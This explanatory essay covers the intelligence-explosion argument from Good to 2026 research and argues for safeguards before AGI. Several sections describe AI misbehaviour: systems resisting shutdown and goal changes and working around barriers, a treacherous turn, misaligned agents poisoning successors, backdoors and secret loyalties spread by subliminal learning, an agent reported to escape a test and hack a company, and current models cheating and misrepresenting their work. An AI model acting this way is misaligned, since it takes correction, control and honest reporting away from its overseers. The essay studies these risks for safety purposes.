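# Runaway superintelligence after AGI, and the case for safeguards in AI research

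## What an intelligence explosion is

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) speeds up AI research so much that advances which would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use the term this way in their paper on AI research and development (R&D), *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, and conclude, from evidence they call preliminary, that such an acceleration is possible. The paper's 22 authors include the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

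Similar feedback already exists in computer chip design, where better chips power better design tools. Chan and colleagues argue that AI may differ because AI systems could do a growing share, perhaps all, of the research that produces their successors. Those who fear this outcome expect that people would then have too little time, and too small a part in the research, to find and correct faults, so they want safeguards in place beforehand.

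### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its classic form in a few lines. Set out as steps, it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
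4. Those machines could do the same again, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

The first three steps are hard to fault. The definition covers every intellectual activity, including engineering. People will have designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so a machine that is better than people at engineering should be able to improve on it.

The argument depends mainly on the fourth step. Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) points out that he left the repetition implicit, and a process can repeat forever without going far. If each new machine brings half the improvement of the previous one, the total gain never exceeds twice the first improvement. If the improvements stay the same size or grow, there is no such limit. The premises don't determine which of these cases holds, or how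 long the generation time is, meaning the time from one AI system to the successor it helps build. Ability that doubled every week would be a very different event from ability that doubled every five years.

Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition applies to the claim about inventions but not to the explosion itself, because a machine that is not docile could design better machines just as well. The condition is also demanding, since people would have to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself and trust its answer. Good left the condition out when he repeated the point about the last invention in his conclusions.

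His paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he thought it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He also raised the possibility that the human race would become redundant, and wrote of the machine's value that "the sign is uncertain". He wrongly predicted that such a machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century, but his argument does not depend on the date.

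### Earlier and later versions

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage (timeline in Muehlhauser, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012). The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which many count as the start of AI as a field, included self-improvement in their list of seven problems to study (Hall, *Self-improving AI*, 2007).

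In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Ray Solomonoff (1985) proposed a timetable for an intelligence explosion. He treated a machine that could usefully work on its own improvement as a critical point, and noted that the programs of his day had failed at this. In his account, the runaway begins with about ten thousand machines of roughly human ability, which together match the computer science community and help speed up the construction of more machines. It does not require a machine smarter than every human. In his equations, growth then becomes infinite within a finite time.

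The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, expected minds greater than human ones to create still greater ones on ever shorter time scales. He called this "the Singularity", a word he traced to the mathematician John von Neumann, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not faced its consequences. Such a machine, Vinge argued, would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, argued for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century.

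In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) took as his default case a single "seed" AI that is designed to improve itself and becomes superintelligent very quickly. It would then have, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power. He thought this was both the most likely course and the one with the highest stakes, and the rest of the paper is about goals that would stay benevolent throughout. The scenario researchers discuss in 2026 looks more like Solomonoff's. Chan and colleagues describe a growing workforce of AI systems that does research inside a company and builds the next generation of systems.

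### AGI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human performance in almost every intellectual field. This definition is slightly weaker than Good's, which allowed no exceptions. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. Reaching one of these does not guarantee that the next will follow.

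Good discussed the gap between AGI and superintelligence in response to B. V. Bowden, who had argued on British television in 1962 that a machine only as intelligent as a person would not be worth building, because people already have an easier way to make human brains. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, it could probably be made ultraintelligent at double the cost. He presented this estimate as a guess about engineering.

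Hall showed where the guess could fail. If people can build an AI equal to themselves, that AI could build another equal, but it does not follow that either the AI or its makers could keep improving without limit. He also distinguished speed from ability. Based on the past improvement of computers, he predicted that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would work a thousand times as fast as people and read a book in a second, but it might not be able to learn anything that the slower version couldn't. Vinge similarly doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life.

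Speed and numbers may still be enough for AI research, since capable researchers can achieve far more in a thousand years than a dog can. Hall himself considered the scientific community the most compelling argument for open-ended improvement, because it has no evident limit on what it can learn in the long run and a set of human-level machines could imitate it.

A superintelligence would not necessarily improve itself. Its owners might keep it away from AI research or deny it the computing power it would need. Good mentioned a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job, though he thought that even this machine could change itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. Self-improvement can also begin long before superintelligence. Ord's use of the term covers cases in which people still do almost all of the work, such as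 an AI-assisted search for better ways to train neural networks in 2016 and a more efficient method of multiplying matrices, a basic operation in AI, in 2022.

Recursive self-improvement does not have to end in an explosion. Ord's definition includes gains that quickly fizzle out and gains that only multiply the speed of progress by some amount. Evidence that AI helps build better AI is therefore not, by itself, evidence that progress will run away.

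### Software and chips, efficiency and capability

AI can improve through advances in hardware or software. Hardware advances give developers more and better computing power, usually called compute. Software advances, as Chan and colleagues use the term, cover data, algorithms, code and the way a company organises its research. A company can use a better model in its own laboratories almost immediately, while a better chip usually requires years of manufacturing and construction before it can be used.

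Solomonoff's runaway depended on ever cheaper machines. The kind that gets the most attention in 2026 is a software intelligence explosion, which would come from better algorithms, data and code alone, on a roughly fixed stock of chips.

Another distinction is between improvements in efficiency and improvements in capability. An efficiency improvement lets a system do the same tasks with less compute, while a capability improvement lets it do tasks that earlier systems could not. If a company's chips can run 10,000 copies of a model at once, an efficiency improvement that halves the compute for each task lets the same chips do the work of 20,000 copies. The company has twice the labour, but no copy can do anything new. With a capability improvement, the model could finish a project that every earlier model had failed to finish, however many copies the company assigned to it. Developers can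 partly convert efficiency into capability, because more efficient training lets them train a more capable model on the same budget.

Ord points out that recent mathematical models of self-improvement have often tracked efficiency rather than intelligence itself, which is very difficult to measure. He says these models describe an efficiency explosion, or more exactly a labour explosion. He regards them as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on raising intelligence wherever that was more effective.

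### How a model is trained, run and used for research

Most of the AI systems in question are large language models. Each is an artificial neural network, a long calculation that uses a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, to turn an input such as a text into an output. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to include a very large artificial neural network, and its teachers to use positive and negative reinforcement. Both guesses fit present practice fairly well.

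Training sets a neural network's weights. In the first stage, the developer feeds the network enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet. The network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and after each prediction the training software adjusts the weights to make the right answer a little more likely. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more.

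A second stage, post-training, shapes the model for use. Developers give the model worked examples by experts and problems whose answers a program can check, as in mathematics or coding. The model makes many attempts, and the training software reinforces whatever led to success. Developers can repeat this stage on the same model without a new long training run each time. All of this uses training compute.

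Once training stops, the weights stay fixed, and the developer can put as many copies of the model to work as there are chips to run them. Each copy reads its input and writes its output one fragment at a time, using inference compute. Solomonoff pointed out in 1985 that teaching the first very intelligent machine costs a great deal, but the next one costs very little because its owners can transfer what the first has learned.

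An agent is a model inside a program that lets it act. The program gives the model a goal. The model then writes commands, such as opening a file or starting a job on other computers, and the program carries them out and adds the results to the model's input. This cycle repeats until the model finishes or reaches a limit on time or cost.

Suppose a company asks a research agent to make training cheaper. The agent reads the existing training code and changes part of it. It trains a small model with the new version, compares the result with the old version's, and keeps the change if it helped. These trial runs use experimental compute, which takes chips that could otherwise run the agents themselves or train the next large model. Chan and colleagues describe an early system that went further: it generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop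 at a leading machine-learning conference.

The agent does not usually change its own weights while it works. Its improvements reach a successor only when the developer uses the new code or data to train the next model, tests that model and puts it to work, which completes one turn of the loop. People can intervene at any of these steps as long as they still take part in them.

### AI in December 2026

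Much of this loop already operates. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and that the best ones complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from a few seconds in 2023. People still have to step in because these systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve. Writing in September, Chan and colleagues judged that productivity gains had not yet reached the level that would set off an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems were probably approaching it. How fast AI would then improve and what protections developers and governments should have in place by that time are open questions.

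## Why safeguards are urged before AGI

A safeguard is anything that keeps an AI system correctable or limits the harm it can do, whether in the system, in the company that runs it or in law. Engineers and lawmakers often add safeguards after accidents show where a technology fails. Those who urge safeguards before AGI argue that this may not work for AI that builds its own successors, because people could lose the ability to correct it before they notice anything wrong.

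The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, complained that he had not found a clear logical argument for this kind of fear anywhere. He had to piece one together himself, and his version relied on a "hard takeoff", meaning a very fast explosion. A version that depends less on speed has six premises:

1. The goals of an advanced AI system may differ from those its developers intended.
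2. A capable system with the wrong goals has reason to resist correction.
3. AI systems that help build their successors can pass their faults on to them.
4. People who hand the research over to AI lose both the opportunity and the skill to find those faults.
5. AI progress may outrun testing, law and other defences.
6. Whoever controls the most advanced systems may escape the checks that others place on their power.

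If these premises hold, people who start building safeguards only once AI does most of the research may be too late. The premise about power is partly independent of the others, since it would apply even if AI did exactly what its owners wanted.

### How goals come out wrong

Yudkowsky (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a draft chapter for a 2008 book, sorted failed attempts at a safe AI into two loose groups. In a technical failure, the system does not work the way its developers think it does. In a philosophical failure, the developers build what they meant to build, but it was the wrong thing to aim for. If a developer wants an honest model and gets one that flatters its users, the failure is technical. If the developer had aimed for the highest possible user approval and achieved it, the failure would be philosophical. Either kind could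 do harm, but only the technical kind is misalignment, which means that a system pursues goals other than those its developers intended.

Yudkowsky feared false confidence more than ignorance, which he did not think was deadly as long as developers knew that they did not know how to build a safe system. Civil engineers can promise that a bridge will carry 30 tons because they choose a design they understand and add a safety margin. Alchemists expected their recipes to produce gold without understanding them in this way. He imagined AI researchers accumulating algorithms that worked, without deeply understanding how the whole system behaved, and believing that it would be friendly.

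Language model training in 2026 partly resembles this picture. Training sets the weights automatically, so nobody writes a model's goals by hand, and developers have to infer them from its behaviour and from partial studies of its internal workings.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued against relying on a very intelligent system to notice that its goals were bad and drop them. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve an end. A system could be superb at all of this and have no aim except to count the grains of sand on a particular island. Bostrom allowed that there may be moral facts that would move any fully rational being, but he argued that a system could plan extremely well while lacking whatever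 it takes to grasp them.

The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones training is likely to produce. Models that learn from human writing may acquire something like human values much more often than a random draw from all possible minds would. Yudkowsky himself warned against assuming that an AI would do something because it could. A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, he wrote, but that doesn't mean the future will be full of them. He applied the point equally to predictions that AI will wipe out humanity and predictions that it will cure diseases. The premise is therefore only that an AI's goals may turn out wrong.

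### Why a capable system might resist correction

Wrong goals would matter less if people could always change them. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". In a conference talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he used the example of a robot whose goal is to play chess.

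The robot chooses whichever actions lead to the most chess. It can't play once someone switches it off, so it rates any action that allows this as bad. It will try to prevent the switch-off even without fear of death or hostility towards people. For the same reason, it has grounds to acquire more computers, which would let it play more or better chess. It also has reason to protect its goal, because it would play less chess if someone reprogrammed it to care about another game.

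Bostrom generalized the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which states that certain intermediate aims help with many final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He objected to the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People have no drive to file their tax returns, for example, but most file them to stay out of trouble and get on with other things.

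Bostrom thought goal preservation was more fundamental than survival for software. A program that can make exact copies of itself has little reason to preserve any one copy. This matters for safeguards because a system might accept the shutdown of one copy but still resist retraining that would change the goals of all of them.

There are exceptions. Bostrom listed four situations in which an agent might change its own final goals:

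- other agents can inspect its goals, and a change would help it win their trust
- others have preferences about its goals, which it has reason to satisfy or frustrate
- it has a goal about its own goals, such as becoming more compassionate
- storing part of a goal costs more than that part is likely to be worth.

A system could have goals about its own goals, so developers could try to build one that values being open to correction. Omohundro's qualification that the tendencies appear unless developers counteract them also allows for this. If he is right, developers need a reliable way to counteract them.

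Bostrom's argument for self-preservation also assumes a goal that extends some way into the future, which not every system has. A model that answers a question and stops would gain little by continuing to run, while an agent in the middle of a long research project would gain more. Developers are trying to build agents that work on their own for longer, which makes their systems more like those the argument describes.

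Simple barriers may not be enough. Omohundro considered denying a system access to its own code and giving it an aversion to changing itself. He expected a capable system to look for ways around either measure, for instance by building another agent to make the change. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had escaped confinement during a security test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*).

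An AI system's tendency to protect its goals would help people if those goals were good. Yudkowsky wrote that he would refuse a pill that made him enjoy committing murder, because he currently prefers that other people not die. A system with good goals would have a similar reason to keep them. The outcome therefore depends heavily on which goals a system has when it first becomes able to defend them, and developers can shape those goals freely only before then. Yudkowsky concluded that developers must solve the problem of giving AI good goals before AGI exists.

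### How faults pass to successors

AI systems can write the training data for the next model, grade its answers and change the code that trains it. A fault in one system can pass to the next by any of these routes.

In one harmless case, OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their answers, starting with GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces much of the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which the company unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors with creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* adds that this personality accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and that a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI withdrew the personality and removed the faulty reward.

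Anyone could see this fault, yet it grew across model generations before the company found the cause. A fault such as a tendency to describe safety test results a little too favourably would be harder to see, because no single word would reveal it.

A model can also pass traits to another model through data that appear unrelated to those traits, an effect known as subliminal learning. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers, then train a second model, the student, on those numbers alone. The student sometimes picks up the obsession, although the numbers never mention cats and a filter would find nothing to remove. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) describes the safety concern that data from a misaligned model could quietly make other models misaligned.

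*Beyond Owls* (2026) tested whether traits more complex than a fondness for cats can pass in the same way. In one experiment, the researchers trained a teacher on 50,000 examples until it could imitate a small neural network with 420 randomly chosen values, an arbitrary skill that a student could hardly have picked up elsewhere. They found that subliminal learning can transfer both learned abilities and backdoors, which are behaviours that stay hidden until a particular trigger appears.

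It is unclear how far this applies to the way companies build new models. In most of the experiments, the teacher and student come from the same base model, which resembles giving an existing model further training but not training a new one from scratch. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves computation by adjusting a small set of added values and leaving the original weights unchanged. If that is right, a company that retrains the whole network may not see the effect. Earlier researchers found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI does not disclose how its service for customising those models works, so outsiders cannot tell from these results whether the effect depends on LoRA.

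A system could also pass on its goals deliberately. An agent with reason to protect its goals would have reason to build them into its successor, and a research agent would have access to the data and code needed to do so. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of later ones in this way. People could also plant a goal in a system that will help build others.

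In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, discusses its own progress towards automated AI research. It says the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as they build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood until people lose control. Anthropic also describes a better outcome, in which the models are aligned and skilled enough to find safety methods that people have missed, or wise enough to stop if they cannot. It says this is the part of the future it is least certain about.

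A small risk in each generation adds up over many generations. Suppose each new generation has a 2% chance of acquiring a fault that nobody detects and that all later generations inherit. The chance that ten generations in a row avoid such a fault is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%, which leaves about an 18% chance that the tenth generation carries one.

The 2% is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. A risk of 0.5% per generation would give about 5% over ten generations, and a risk of 5% would give about 40%. The calculation also treats the generations as independent. In practice the same company may reuse its tests, so their strengths and blind spots will tend to carry over from one generation to the next.

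The formula does not include time, so ten generations carry the same 18% risk whether they take ten months or twenty years. A slower pace helps only if people use the extra time to look for faults. If later checks caught half of the faults before they did damage, the risk would fall to about 10%.

### How people lose the chance and the skill to check

Those later checks depend on people who can make them. Chan and colleagues expect that as people take less part in AI research, they could lose the opportunities and expertise to find and fix problems.

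Researchers who write code themselves often notice faults when a result looks odd or a program behaves unexpectedly. If an agent does the work and hands over a summary, they see only what is in the summary. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report on a July 2025 workshop with participants from AI companies, government and universities. They conclude that close human oversight would be possible in principle, but they expect automated research to produce less that people can read and to leave less time for reading it, while competition pushes companies to move fast. Researchers already struggle to understand everything that today's systems produce.

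Anthropic has met an early form of this problem. Its models write code faster than its staff can review it. One employee described days when everything breaks for no obvious reason, and added, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Another missed the small favours colleagues used to ask of each other, such as help getting a script to run. Each favour had created "a little mutual awareness", which asking Claude does not. These are individual remarks, not measurements, but they suggest that a company can lose informal ways of noticing trouble without anyone deciding to give them up.

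The skill needed for review is harder to restore than the time for it. A company can give its staff more time by slowing down for a month, but it cannot quickly replace researchers who once understood the system in detail and have since spent years giving instructions to agents. New recruits may never have done the work by hand.

AI can take over some of the checking. Anthropic found that an automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service, which the engineers who wrote the code had missed. Anthropic could count these bugs because they had already caused incidents. Nobody can measure in the same way how well a reviewer finds undiscovered faults, particularly if the same model writes and reviews the code and brings the same fault to both tasks. Chan and colleagues call the reliable use of AI for oversight an unsolved challenge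 and note that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee.

### When progress outruns testing and law

If AI progress became ten times as fast as it is now, two years of progress at today's pace would take about ten weeks.

If AI research sped up tenfold, a regulator that needed six months to study a new model would finish after five years' worth of progress at the old rate, and its findings would describe a system the company had long since replaced. The tenfold speedup is an assumption, and AI research may not reach it.

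Faster AI progress would speed up some things more than others. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could help people design either, but a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time. They consider computer security more balanced, since attack and defence are both largely digital, though the organisations defending themselves may still act slowly.

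This is starting to happen at today's pace. In the first weeks of a project called Glasswing, an Anthropic model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic says the hard part of defence has shifted from finding such flaws to fixing them quickly enough.

The order in which abilities arrive also matters, because a model that can help design dangerous viruses may appear before safeguards against misuse are ready. When progress is slow, developers and governments can notice this and adjust, but when it is fast they may face several new dangers at once.

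Outsiders would find it especially hard to keep up if AI research accelerated. Toner and colleagues note that companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. Faster research could widen the gap between internal and public systems. Outsiders might then learn of a large advance only from its effects, and legislators could not make rules for it beforehand because they would not know about it.

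An important limit to this argument is that AI could progress faster than it changes the world. Even AI that surpasses people in every field would have to wait for experiments to finish, factories to obtain specialised materials and regulators to give approval. Chan and colleagues accept that such delays might prevent a great acceleration of technology in general. The delays would give society more time to deal with new weapons or lost jobs, but they would help less against a system already acting beyond its operators' control on computer networks.

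### How checks on power could erode

Even if developers solved misalignment and every system did what its owner asked, the person giving the instructions could become the danger. Courts, elections, rival companies and foreign states all limit what any one actor can do, but Chan and colleagues argue that these checks depend on no single actor being far better than the rest at making plans and carrying them out.

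An intelligence explosion could undo existing checks on power in several ways. A state with a modest lead in military research could turn it into a decisive one, for example in cyber operations. Rivals who saw this coming might threaten that state or attack first. A group with secret access to the best systems could use them to persuade key decision-makers. In the longer run, governments may hand important jobs to AI. Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. AI in those jobs could make their cooperation unnecessary.

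*Beyond Owls* mentions models with secret loyalties, which behave well unless they see a way to quietly advance the interests of a particular person or government. If someone planted such a loyalty in a system that does AI research, every model it helped to build might inherit the loyalty, giving that person influence over them all.

The spread of technology works against this, because no one stays ahead for long if rivals soon have systems of similar ability. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that openly available models trail the best closed ones by four months. That lead is short at today's pace, but at ten times the pace it would equal more than three years of present progress. The lag might shrink as the pace rose, since those behind would also have better AI, but companies might also stop releasing or describing their best systems.

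Safeguards against misalignment do not solve this problem and could make it worse, because a system that always obeys is more useful to a tyrant than one that sometimes refuses. A complete set of safeguards must limit both what owners can do with their systems and what the systems can do by themselves.

### What depends on speed

The premises do not all need a fast explosion.

| Premise | Does it need a fast explosion? |
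|---|---|
| Goals may come out wrong | No. It depends on how developers train the system. |
| A capable system may resist correction | No. It depends on the system's abilities and on goals that reach into the future. |
| Faults pass to successors | No. A slower pace does give people more time to find them. |
| People lose opportunity and skill | Partly. Lack of time for review comes from speed, but skills fade at any pace once people stop using them. |
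| Progress outruns testing and law | Mostly. Slow institutions can fall behind even at today's pace, but a tenfold pace would leave almost all of them behind. |
| Checks on power erode | Mostly. A short lead becomes decisive only if progress is fast, but governments could replace officials with AI slowly. |

Someone who expects AI to improve gradually over decades still has reason to want safeguards, but the speed of improvement affects how much people can rely on trial and error. In a slow intelligence explosion, a company can release a system, find a fault, correct it and write better tests for the next version. Regulators can also learn from the company's mistakes. In a fast one, several generations of systems may appear before anyone understands the first failure.

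Yudkowsky expected a very fast intelligence explosion, but his advice did not depend on it. He argued that a plan for slow growth fails catastrophically if growth is fast, while technical work for the fast case should still be useful in the slow one. This is a good reason to prepare for both, provided the preparation is not too expensive or harmful. Critics dispute that this condition is met, and they also dispute the argument's premises.

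### Objections and replies

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) compares doubts about AI risk with other kinds of scientific scepticism, looks for their root causes and suggests ways to reduce them among AI researchers. But explaining why people doubt something does not show that they are wrong, and several of their objections have some merit.

One objection to urging safeguards before AGI is that nobody can design them for systems that do not exist yet. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng said in 2015 that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC in 2023 that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe.

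Safety research that depends on a guess about future designs may not apply to the systems that are eventually built, and the history of the field offers some evidence of this. In 2006, Yudkowsky suggested that a self-improving AI might use formal proofs to keep its goals stable as it changed its own code, much as engineers prove that a computer chip is correct. He compared the early hopes for neural networks to alchemy. But the leading systems of 2026 are neural networks, and developers have no such proof of what goals these systems have.

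The objection is weaker against safeguards that do not depend on a system's design, such as outside inspection, incident reports or a reliable way to stop the system. It has also weakened over time because AI systems, unlike turbojets, already do part of the research that leads to their successors, so developers can try out safeguards on them now. Yudkowsky replied that the foundations take years to lay and that people should not count on a long warning.

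Other critics say that engineers learn more from using a technology than from theorising about it. OpenAI's experience with goblins is a fair example, since employees' reports helped reveal a fault that its usual tests had not flagged. Bostrom (2014) answers in *Superintelligence* that a good record with weaker systems can mislead. He imagines a future in which smarter driverless cars have fewer accidents and smarter military robots harm fewer bystanders, so people conclude that the smarter the AI is, the safer it is. They test a far more capable system in a closed environment, where it behaves better as it gets more intelligent, so they release it, with disastrous results.

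Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak because cooperation serves its goals, then stops once it is strong enough that cooperation no longer does. This can happen without deception. Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to make its sponsor happy. For years it is sincerely helpful and makes money, because that is the only way to achieve its goal. Then it becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably.

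This reply can be taken too far, because if good behaviour counts as evidence of danger just as bad behaviour does, no observation could reassure anyone. A more modest version, which is easier to defend, is that developers learn from use about faults that appear while the damage is still repairable, but learn much less about behaviour that appears only when a system has new powers. Developers also often use new models in their own research before the public sees them. If the danger lies in the research itself, it can arise before anyone has learned anything from wider use.

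A more hopeful objection is that AI could do the safety work. The same acceleration that produces more capable systems could produce better ways to test and control them, and AI agents have already outperformed human researchers on one safety problem. Chan and colleagues accept that AI might speed up safety research. But before people can rely on an AI's safety research, they must be able to check it or have good reason to trust the AI, which is the same difficulty as with Good's "docile" machine. Safety work would also have to keep pace with capabilities research, which the same systems would be accelerating. The objection supports using AI for safety research early, while people can still judge the results themselves.

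AI might also remain uneven for years, far better than any human at mathematics or computer security and mediocre elsewhere. Chan and colleagues take this possibility seriously and think it would give society more time to respond. It would also make the more extreme scenarios, in which one system outdoes humanity at everything within months, less likely. But AI research is largely digital work with many clear measures of success, so it could be one of the first fields where AI surpasses humans. A system that was superhuman only at AI research and computer security could still pass on faults or break out of a test environment. The extra time would help only if developers and governments used it to prepare.

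The last objection is that safeguards could themselves do harm. An intelligence explosion could bring forward medical cures and other benefits by years or decades, and if it is delayed, some people may die before those benefits arrive. Yudkowsky, despite his fears about AI, wrote that it could be a powerful solution to other threats to human survival. Anthropic thinks that more time would probably be a good thing, but warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up. Chan and colleagues add that a government could abuse its powers over AI research by holding back every company except a favoured one.

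Much of this is an objection to delay, not to safeguards themselves. Keeping researchers familiar with a system's details, recording which model produced which training data, or preparing an emergency plan may take some time and money but need not stop research. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare such measures in advance and activate them as the evidence comes in. Stronger measures, such as a pause, do slow progress. The usual defence is that people can make up for lost progress later but may never regain lost control. That defence is sound for humanity as a whole, but a patient who dies waiting for a treatment cannot benefit from later progress.

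How much delay is worth accepting therefore depends a good deal on how likely a fast intelligence explosion is. Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe disagreed widely about this, and new data may not settle the matter, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works. But the participants broadly agreed that such an explosion is possible and that preparation should begin now.

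## How AI that does AI research could speed itself up

People who expect a fast intelligence explosion and people who doubt it can agree that AI will speed up AI research. They disagree about whether each improvement would make the next one come sooner. A feedback loop doesn't guarantee that it would, because improvements also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Most forecasts of a software intelligence explosion use a standard equation from economics to weigh these two effects.

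### One turn of the loop

Each round of AI research can start with more labour than the last, because the previous round produced a better model. The same chips may run more copies of that model, each copy may work faster or choose better experiments, and the model may take over tasks that only people could do before. This larger workforce then finds better software for the next model.

Chan and colleagues argue that a much larger or faster research workforce should speed up AI progress, because progress would probably slow dramatically if today's human researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower. This is good evidence that labour matters, but adding researchers need not have as large an effect as removing them. A company that lost nine tenths of its researchers would have to drop projects it considered worthwhile, while one with ten times as many would add projects it had previously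 passed over.

The AI research workforce could grow quickly even if AI progress didn't accelerate. The price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates, a fixed budget would pay for a hundred times as many AI researchers after eight months to a little over two years. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of the fall in price, so software improvements alone would take longer. By comparison, the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

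### How many AI researchers the chips could run

A developer needs far more compute to train a model than to run one copy of it, so the chips that trained a model can then run many copies. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate that a developer could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of a leading model of the time, each producing about ten words a second.

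Chan and colleagues estimate the workforce from the amount of text that models produce. Developers measure this in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues take as one researcher's working day. The estimate is then a simple division:

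10^13 tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

That is 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues say the number of tokens per working day could be off by a factor of about ten in either direction, so the range is 2 million to 200 million. The leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, so even 2 million would be an enormous increase.

The estimate assumes that an AI matching human experts would need about as much compute to run as today's models. Forethought notes that the first systems able to do all AI research might instead need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. If so, 10 million copies would do only as much work as a few thousand people. Better software would then reduce the compute needed, so this would delay the huge workforce but not rule it out. The estimate also counts all of OpenAI's inference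 compute, although the company needs much of it to serve customers.

A workforce of 20 million would not produce 20 million times as much as one researcher. Many of the copies would try the same ideas, and they would all need compute for their experiments. A useful model of the loop therefore has to include both the number of researchers and how much each additional one adds.

### When a feedback loop fizzles out

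Forethought illustrates the problem using a simplified example. One AI does all the research and writes one paper a month. After a certain number of papers, the software becomes twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two AIs, which together write two papers a month. Each further doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AIs again, without making any of them cleverer.

Everything then depends on how many papers each doubling takes:

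| | Fizzle | Steady growth | Explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers needed for the first three doublings | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| AIs at work during each doubling | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 4 |
| Months each doubling takes | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

Improvements get harder to find in all three columns, so growing difficulty alone does not rule out an explosion. Progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before, and slows if it takes more than twice as much, because the growing workforce cannot keep up.

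In the explosion column, the doubling times shrink so fast that they never add up to more than eight months, however many doublings there are. Taken literally, this means infinite progress within eight months. No real process could do that, so the example must stop applying before then.

### The growth model

Chan and colleagues use a more general version of the same idea, taken from the economics of innovation:

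dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software quality. One way to measure it is by how much less compute the software needs than software from some starting year to reach the same performance. The term dA/dt is the rate at which A increases. E is effective research labour, the number of human or AI researchers adjusted for their speed and skill.

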